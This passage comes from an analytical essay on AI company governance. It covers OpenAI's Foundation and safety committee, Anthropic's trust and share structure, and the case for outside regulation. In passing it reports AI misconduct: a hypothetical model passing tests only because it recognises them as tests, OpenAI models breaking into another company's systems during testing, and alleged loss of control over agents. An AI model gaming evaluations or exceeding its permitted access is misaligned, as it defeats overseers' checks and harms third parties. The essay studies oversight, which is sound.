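These rights last only while the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of mission. But he cannot veto the change, so he would have to persuade the Foundation or a court to block it within those three weeks, or try to undo it afterwards.

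### What directors may consider

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires its board to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues". In the first section's release decision, an ordinary PBC board can weigh the company's gain V and possible loss W against the public's benefit B and possible loss H in almost any proportion. OpenAI Group's directors must leave out V and W, so they should approve a release only if B is larger than pH, which means the probability of catastrophe p must be below B/H. With the earlier figures, that is 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. This is about half the threshold for society as a whole, because the company's own $2 billion gain no longer counts.

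But directors can still take revenue into account by arguing that it serves the mission. A director might say that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is one in which power is "broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agrees has a sincere, mission-based reason to release a model widely. The rule forbids directors to approve a release because it will enrich shareholders, but they may still believe that what benefits OpenAI also benefits humanity.

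### The committee's powers

The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. This power matters because OpenAI sets those thresholds in advance, in its safety framework, and they may not cover a new danger.

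The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, is not allowed to be a director of OpenAI Group. He attends its board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors. The Foundation can also ask the Group for staff, research and access to models, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

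These powers are strong on paper, but their limits are secret. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public can't tell whether "safety and security" covers, for example, a military contract.

### One disputed release

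Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that stays below every threshold in its safety framework. Three researchers suspect that the model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them as tests, and they want two more months to find out. The sales team has promised customers the model for next week.

Somebody must first tell the committee about the researchers' doubts. Kolter is entitled to what the Group's board learns, but that doesn't help him if executives don't tell the board. Executives might not think they were hiding anything if they treated the complaint as a question of product quality and settled it themselves.

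If the doubts do reach the committee, its members have to judge them. They are part-time directors with no known staff of their own, so they would probably ask the company to run the extra tests and then rely on its account of the results. Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, know enough to ask good questions, but neither has time to do two months of testing himself.

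Next, the committee has to vote for a halt. Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who don't also sit on the Group's board, so any other member who votes for a halt would be delaying a product from a company they also direct. Directors have the same duty on safety in both roles, but in other Group business the same person may have to worry about missed revenue.

OpenAI Group must then obey. If its executives argued that the dispute fell outside the committee's authority, the Foundation could go to court over the contract or dismiss the Group's directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so a majority of six for either step would need at least four of their votes. The Foundation's board could instead reduce the committee's powers. It must notify Bonta before any material change, but it doesn't need his consent.

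That leaves the attorneys general. Senior executives of OpenAI Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. But the memorandum doesn't require anyone to report a disputed release. If Bonta heard of one, he could take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A ruling might come after the launch but would still be useful, because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

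If reporting, review, the vote and compliance each worked 90% of the time, independently of one another, all four would work only about 66% of the time. But the failures would tend to occur together, since a chief executive who withheld information from the committee would probably also resist its orders. The employees and investors who defeated the board in 2023 could also oppose it again, though they would have much less reason to fight a two-month delay than Altman's dismissal.

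### Why supporters think the rule binds

A ban is easier to check than an ordinary PBC's duty to balance interests, which, as The Fletcher School notes, leaves the weighing to the board. Minutes showing that directors had approved a risky model to meet a sales target would be evidence that OpenAI Group's board had broken its charter. At another PBC, the same minutes might show only that the board had given shareholders' interests some weight, as the law requires.

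The rule also protects cautious directors. If a shareholder lost money because of a delay and complained that the board had ignored investors, the directors could answer that their charter required them to. *Drakes Landing* suggests that they would probably win even without the rule, but directors who fear a lawsuit may find an explicit instruction in the charter more reassuring than a favourable precedent.

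Supporters can add that outsiders can enforce OpenAI's arrangement. Only shareholders can sue over how a PBC strikes its balance, but the attorneys general supervise the Foundation on the public's behalf. Not For Private Gain thinks the attorneys general could in principle step in if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The group also thinks they might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before 2025, because they now have regular meetings and can enforce specific promises.

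This praise carries some weight because it comes from opponents of the restructuring. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's leading members, discussed what the attorneys general had saved. His group calls the outcome substantially better than the December 2024 plan but significantly worse than the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the business directly. Taylor makes the larger claim that OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

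Others doubt that the new powers mean much. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to do so and lost, but whether the nonprofit imposes its values on the business is the right test of the new structure.

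### Two formal delays

The best evidence against Weissman's view is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback.

So the committee does use its power, and the company has complied. The testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, leaves out which models were delayed, for how long, and what worried the committee. It would fit either a week's delay to finish paperwork or three months spent fixing a dangerous fault. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

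### The September 2026 audit

Not For Private Gain went through the conditions one by one in September 2026 and rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 of them.

| Rating | Number of conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | SSC's approval right; regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
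| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Second Foundation-only director; annual public report |

The group had campaigned against the restructuring, and one of the audit's authors, Nathan Calvin, is also among Anthropic's critics. That history matters more for the audit's three ratings of potential noncompliance, which are judgements, than for its list of who sits on which board. The authors do credit OpenAI where they find reason to.

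The weakest of these is about the mission-only rule. The auditors' main evidence is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing. The incident shows that OpenAI's precautions were poor, but directors who thought only of the mission could also have misjudged the danger or never heard of it. Showing a breach would require evidence of what the directors considered, and OpenAI hasn't even said whether the SSC knew of the earlier warning signs.

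The criticism about staff is stronger. The Foundation has hired people to give money away, but the auditors found no public evidence that anyone is employed to help the committee supervise the business. At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. The Foundation's board has the final say on what support it reasonably needs from the Group, so if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation has either not asked for them or not insisted.

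### Why the boards overlap

OpenAI says in *Our structure* that the overlap between the two boards keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 misjudged the company's staff and Microsoft, and people who sit on both boards should know the business better. But being closer to the business also makes them somewhat less independent, and the Foundation's power to dismiss the Group's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards.

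Outside business ties make the problem worse. According to the audit, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, who were appointed in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), both lead banks that buy from OpenAI. Their ties seem fairly mild, because a bank's chief executive has little to gain from the early release of a dangerous model. Altman's ties are larger, with more than $2 billion of personal stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026.

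### A second independent director

The conditions gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had not done so when the auditors wrote, but on 9 September 2026 it appointed Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the Group's board. He remains an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will not work on OpenAI matters or model evaluations there.

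Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two Foundation directors who aren't on the Group's board. Under California's version, "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) will serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, this means that someone already on both boards should have left the Group's board. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards in October 2025, and nine of eleven do now, so the overlap has fallen only from 88% to 82%. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless accepts that the appointment met the minimum.

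Christiano's arrival probably changes the committee more than you would expect from these percentages. He wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk considerably if it acted well. A member with these views is unlikely to approve a doubtful release quietly, and his resignation would embarrass the company. But he has only one vote, and he arrived a week after OpenAI released Astra, its most capable model at the time.

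### The annual report and the public offering

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that shows progress toward its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to define "safety and security", say when and why the committee had delayed models, and give figures for the committee's staff and budget. OpenAI could provide most of this in a few pages without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

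OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

The memorandum has no provision that ends the Foundation's rights when the shares are listed. The Class N powers continue while the Foundation holds the stock, and OpenAI Group can't give new investors a vote on directors without the Foundation's approval. But a listing would weaken the Foundation's defence against shareholders who want to remove a director. The auditors estimate that a funding round in March 2026 may already have reduced its stake from 26% to 22.3%. If a public offering then added new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake would fall to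 about 20%. The other shareholders would then need about 83% of their votes to remove a director, compared with 90% in October 2025.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after an offering. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, has gone further and asked Bonta to intervene. The Foundation can refuse any new terms that investors demand, but nine of its directors are also directors of the company seeking the investment.

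### California goes to court

When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and similar failures, which he blamed on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both OpenAI Group and the Foundation that is supposed to oversee it.

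Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the orders Bonta seeks would matter far more than the penalties.

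OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

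The complaint describes that engagement very differently, saying OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before their regular meetings. If the complaint is right, the office did not learn what it needed from those meetings and had to use subpoenas and then a lawsuit. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could also use against a developer with no nonprofit or safety committee.

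## The case for a trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company but elect most of its directors. The trustees can't halt a release or dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they have to choose directors who would do so if necessary. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its founders new powers, some of which limit the trust.

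### Why the founders chose a trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. In 2021 they set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors give up profit for the public's sake but gives them no particular reason to do so. As Anthropic pointed out when it announced the trust in 2023, shareholders elect directors, can remove or sue them, and often pay them in shares. All of this pushes directors towards the shareholders' financial interests.

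The founders thought this mattered more in AI than in most industries because of externalities, a deal's harms and benefits to people who have no part in it. The general public bears most of H, the loss in the first section's release decision, but can't bargain with a company the way customers, workers and suppliers can. Laws restrain other businesses with large externalities, such as banks and weapons makers, but Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with AI, so the company had to adjust its own governance.

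Anthropic created "a different kind of stockholder", a trust that holds a special class of stock called Class T. The stock is worthless as an investment, but it gives the trust the right to elect and remove certain directors. To stay on the board, those directors have to satisfy trustees who gain nothing from a higher share price.

The trust has the same purpose as the company, so its trustees must ensure that Anthropic balances profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. This makes the trust a milder check than OpenAI's nonprofit. In 2023 one of OpenAI's directors said that the company's destruction might be consistent with the board's mission. An Anthropic trustee would find that harder to say, because the trust's purpose includes the shareholders' financial interests.

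The designers expected the trustees to intervene rarely. Anthropic's view is that most of its decisions involve no conflict between profit and the public interest, and that the trust exists for the "extreme events" that might cause one. For example, the trustees could make sure executives had good reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks, or to protect it from theft by a foreign state, before trying to be first to market.

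Investors had a voice on Anthropic's board, but no investor could control it alone. Anthropic created a board seat for the investors in its 2023 funding round and later ones. Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion between them by 2024, but Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said that year that neither held voting shares. An investor could object to the board about a costly delay but could not dismiss the directors who had ordered it.

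The founders also wanted to avoid a crisis like OpenAI's. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that "stability is a key." A spokesperson added that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had chosen three of the five directors. The trustees cannot do so themselves, but the directors they elect can dismiss a chief executive, as any board can. Hadfield thought something like Altman's dismissal could happen at Anthropic.

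### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Each serves a one-year term, so the trustees regularly decide whether to keep one another. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but according to Morley and colleagues they only have to consider their views.

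*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares. If an early release earned the company $2 billion, as in the first section's example, someone who owned 2% of Anthropic would gain $40 million, while a trustee would gain nothing.

A trustee who owns no shares in the company may still hope to work there. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, which lasted only seven months. But if trustees can move into senior jobs at the company, they have some reason to stay on good terms with its executives. A waiting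 period of a few years before trustees can take such jobs would remove most of this problem and have few drawbacks.

The trustees also have a right to any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse a request only for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding effort that clearly exceeds the benefit. The trustees receive advance notice of some major corporate actions. On paper, this puts them in a better position than the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman. But they still need to know what to ask for, which is difficult for part-time trustees when a company releases models every few weeks.

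### A majority that arrived late

The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two and finally three. The newsletter ailabwatch reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the first election was planned for September 2023. Anthropic announced the trust's first choice, Jay Kreps of the data company Confluent, in May 2024.

According to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter also set a date for the trust to get its third seat, and with it a majority. This would happen on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and TIME reported in 2024 that the trust would be able to elect a majority from November of that year.

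After another 17 months, on 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The board had grown to seven members by then. Kreps left on 22 May. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted three remaining directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders.

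Even the April majority may have depended on one of Anthropic's founders. Kingston thinks Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, among the trust's directors. If he is right, the trustees had themselves brought only three of the seven directors onto the board, and had let a founder keep a seat they could have given to an outsider.

Anthropic can reply that it always meant the trust's power to grow slowly, so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design. The trustees may also have preferred waiting for a good candidate to appointing someone quickly. This is a fair defence of a delay of a few months, but a much less convincing one for 17 months, because choosing directors is the trustees' only strong power, and the company made many of its most important decisions while they were not fully using it.

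### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
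| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class F is a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares the company issues. Without it, the founders would have been a small minority. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic in August 2026, and the prospectus lists nearly equal holdings for all seven founders, between 241 million and 245 million shares each (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). Together they would have had roughly 14% of the company.

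Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). In the filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Without the share, outside investors could have combined to elect directors who would press for faster releases, so it does protect the mission in that respect.

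The founders lose control only after most of them have left. If fewer than three remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). Five founders would therefore have to leave, and the arrangement would then last about another year and a half. If exactly three stayed, any two of them could direct a majority of the general vote.

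Reuters reports that after the Class F share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of directors, who will each serve three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need more than one election to replace most of the board. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he thinks this will happen well after the superhuman AI that the company anticipates has arrived, so the founders will probably still be there when the company makes the decisions the trust was meant for.

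Public shareholders have very little say in the meantime. Anthropic warns them that they can't change the outcome of a director's election "regardless of how they vote". The designers' claim that investors keep a voice was reasonable in 2023, but it is now much weaker. Investors can still sell their shares, complain or, if they hold enough stock, sue.

Investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares despite getting almost no control over the company. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the offering, and few of them asked about governance, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). OpenAI had claimed in 2024 that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity". Anthropic's shares were conventional in one respect, since they carried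 an ordinary, unlimited claim on profits. The offering suggests that large investors are more willing to give up votes than returns.

### A tied board

The trust alone fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders can decide those elections with the Class F share. The seventh director needs both the trust's nomination and the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The Irish Times reports that Jesse Fried, of Fried and Reiter, thinks the changes before the offering "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally alter how the company is governed.

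Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The three directors elected by the trust want to hold it back for three months, and the three elected by shareholders want to sell it now. If the seventh seat is filled, that director breaks the tie. Both sides had to accept the appointment, so the seventh director is unlikely to side reliably with either.

If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three to three, and a tied motion ordinarily fails. A tie therefore blocks a model's release if executives need the board's approval, but allows it if they can release the model unless the board votes to stop them.

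Each side can therefore gain from leaving the seat empty. When release is the default, the founders' committee can keep rejecting nominees until the model is released. When the board has to approve a release, the trustees can delay finding a nominee.

Neither side can win by replacing its own directors, since it already has their votes, but either can end the dispute by giving way. Four founders could use the Class F share to elect a more cautious director, or the trustees could replace one of their directors with somebody who favoured release. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could also decide to wait, which would not require a vote.

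The trustees can generally remove Class T directors. If that power covers the seventh seat, they could dismiss a seventh director who sides with the founders, turning a four-to-three defeat into a tie. They still couldn't fill the seat without the committee's consent.

So when executives can release a model unless the board blocks it, the trust needs at least one vote it doesn't control to stop them or to dismiss the chief executive. With four seats entirely its own, it could have done both alone. Fried is probably right that the change will make little difference most of the time, because most decisions won't split the board this way. But Anthropic created the trust for events like a close vote on a dangerous model.

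### From an investor failsafe to a founder and employee override

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers allowed this because they thought they were unlikely to get such an unusual arrangement right at the first attempt. They called the provision a failsafe, and critics have called it a kill switch. It partly addresses Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians whom nobody can remove.

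In 2024 ailabwatch obtained Anthropic's charter and published the required majorities. From November 2025, shareholders could change the trust's powers in either of two ways:

- holders of 85% of all the votes agreed, leaving out the trust's own stock;
- three groups each agreed: holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from the company's first large funding round, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

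Until that date, the thresholds were 75% of all votes or a simple majority of each group. The increase reflected the designers' theory that the trust would need less correction and more protection as the company's technology grew more powerful.

The failsafe was harder to use than the 85% figure suggests. Changing the relevant parts of the charter also required approval from at least 75% of the board, or six of seven directors. If the trust had elected four of the seven, at least three of those four would have had to vote to weaken the body that elected them. The trustees could have replaced any director who seemed ready to do so.

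This protection may have had a gap. When ailabwatch examined the charter, the trust agreement, a separate contract that sets out the trustees' own rules, was not public. The newsletter feared that the agreement might give the company or its shareholders an easier way to control the trust. One clause that looked suspicious lets some shareholders enforce the trust, but Delaware law permits this for any purpose trust. Still, Anthropic had cited the trust for years as evidence of its good intentions, and it could easily have settled the question by publishing the agreement from the start.

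The public offering changed who can overrule the trustees; according to thezvi, the founders and employees can now do so together. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. These votes expire when the founders' Class F share does.

In 2023, OpenAI's board gave in only after the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders and staff could vote instead, so the trust is better protected against outside investors than against the people who run the company and work there.

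Employees also become a check on the founders, who can't use the override without them. If the trustees blocked a model that many staff also thought was dangerous, the founders might well lose a vote to override them. Tying votes to charitable pledges should partly correct for the "superstakeholder" problem, in which staff with large shareholdings come to favour risky plans, because employees gain nothing personally from a rise in the value of shares they have promised to give away.

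But an employee's votes depend on the amount they pledge, not on the share of their wealth it represents. An employee who pledges $10 million of stock and keeps $40 million gets ten times the votes of a colleague who pledges $1 million and keeps nothing. Early employees, who have the most stock, will tend to have the most votes and the most personal wealth at stake.

### Whether the founders need watching

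Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, says the founders' voting power means that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". His group has long opposed giving founders far more votes than their financial stakes would justify. It wants to protect investors, but people worried about safety can make the same complaint. Nasdaq's rules add to the founders' influence. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and doesn't need an independent nominating committee, which has let it put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on that committee.

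The best defence of the founders is that they have less reason than most owners to chase money. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. A founder with 2% of a company worth $1.3 trillion has $26 billion and will keep about $5.2 billion. If an early release earned the company $2 billion, that founder's share would be $40 million, or $8 million after the pledge. It is hard to believe that a founder with $5.2 billion would knowingly risk a catastrophe for another $8 million.

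A decision to stop developing stronger models for years would be different, because it might cost a founder billions. The founders' judgement could also be affected by their belief that Anthropic can make AI safer only if it stays near the front of the industry. A person who sincerely believes this can talk themselves into releasing a model whose safety is in doubt without any thought of profit, and no charitable pledge will prevent it. Independent trustees are useful mainly because they may not share that belief, or may hold it less strongly than people who have spent years building the company.

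### What the trustees know about AI safety

Two of the first five trustees had well-known expertise in the risks of advanced AI. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job, and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. By August 2026 the trust had only three members, although its design calls for five. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

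With only three trustees, two could outvote the third on who should direct a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Kingston thinks the trustees cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of AI less well, though he notes that Bernanke has endorsed a book on that danger. Mowshowitz similarly calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

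Supporters can answer that trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models. A former central banker may be a good judge of who will stay calm in a crisis and stand up to a chief executive. The trustees can also ask the company for resources and advice.

This would be more reassuring if the trustees had chosen directors who knew AI safety. Their known choices are Kreps, Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, all of whom made their names running companies. At the time of the October filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has relevant experience from years of deciding whether drugs are safe enough to sell, but neither member is a specialist in AI safety. OpenAI's committee has two such specialists. If Anthropic's safety staff disagreed about whether a model was hiding its aims, the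 directors would depend heavily on executives to explain who was right.

The trust could fix much of this with its next few appointments. It had two vacancies in August, and filling one with an AI safety researcher would replace some of the knowledge it lost when Christiano left.

### Evidence of influence

Besides electing board members, the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg and Pau. The trustees also reportedly supported Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations.

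That report is weak evidence of the trust's power, because Anthropic's executives also wanted to limit the release. The trustees may have made the decision easier to defend to investors, but the company would probably have made it without them. A case in which the trustees wanted a delay and the executives didn't would be better evidence. Zico Kolter's sworn testimony about two formal delays is closer to that kind of evidence for OpenAI's committee, though he didn't say how costly the delays were.

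The trust might also work without any visible conflict. Executives who expect the trustees to replace a lenient director may drop a risky plan before anybody objects. Underwood, who agrees with the company's priorities, said that Anthropic "will choose to do things in favour of safety" over making money, according to The Irish Times. But he could have said the same of a company whose founders cared about safety and whose trust did nothing. Anthropic could help outsiders judge whether the trust affects decisions by publishing, after a suitable delay, what the trustees asked for and whether the company agreed.

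## The case for rules made outside the companies

A profit cap, a safety committee or a trust can restrain only the company that adopts it. Even the conditions that two attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring bind only OpenAI. Rivals can still sell what a careful company holds back. People who find this argument decisive want rules that cover every frontier developer, which someone outside the companies would have to make and enforce.

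### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have each finished a model and can release it now or wait for more tests. If both wait, each earns $10 billion. A company that releases while the other waits takes $6 billion of business from it. But every release costs each company $4 billion in expected losses, because an accident at one would scare off the other's customers and bring harsher laws.

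| A's choice | B's choice | A's profit without a rule | A's profit with an expected penalty of $3 billion for releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Release | Wait | $12 billion | $9 billion |
| Wait | Release | $0 | $0 |
| Release | Release | $2 billion | −$1 billion |

Without a rule, A earns $2 billion more by releasing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release and each earns $2 billion, when each could have earned $10 billion if neither had released. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the public's losses, which make the outcome worse.

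With the penalty, A earns more by waiting, whatever B does. Any expected penalty above $2 billion has this effect. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if regulators catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $4 billion. A regulator that can block the release doesn't need a fine.

The dilemma assumes that executives care only about profit. Suppose they would also give up $3 billion to avert the danger, which they can do only if both companies wait. If B waits, waiting is then worth $13 billion to A, more than the $12 billion from releasing. If B releases, A can't avert the danger, so it still prefers the $2 billion from releasing to the nothing it would get by waiting. Each company would wait if it trusted the other to wait, so a reliable way to check on each other might be enough to stop both from releasing.

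The two companies can't simply sign a contract to hold back products, because competitors who make such agreements risk breaking antitrust law. That is presumably one reason Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wants government support for them.

### What a careful leader can do alone

The best objection to the claim that one company's restraint achieves nothing is that a developer with a long lead loses few customers by waiting a few weeks. The game does not capture this because it treats the companies as equals. If releasing early won A only $3 billion of B's business, it would leave A $1 billion worse off, so A would wait even without a rule.

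By slowing down, the leading company can give the world only as much extra time as its lead, which among American developers is often just a few months. Its rivals don't have to slow down too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was delaying its next big training run.

A leader might also set a norm. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

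There is one fairly clear case of a norm spreading. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. But a company loses far less business by letting in evaluators than by accepting a long delay, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay too.

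### Insiders who gave up on self-regulation

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, concluded in a 2024 Economist article that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

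Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, describes nearly the same game. In a talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he said that even at companies with well-meaning leaders, "it's a question of survival", and that the only way out is democratic rules that apply to all of them. In September he told the UN Security Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

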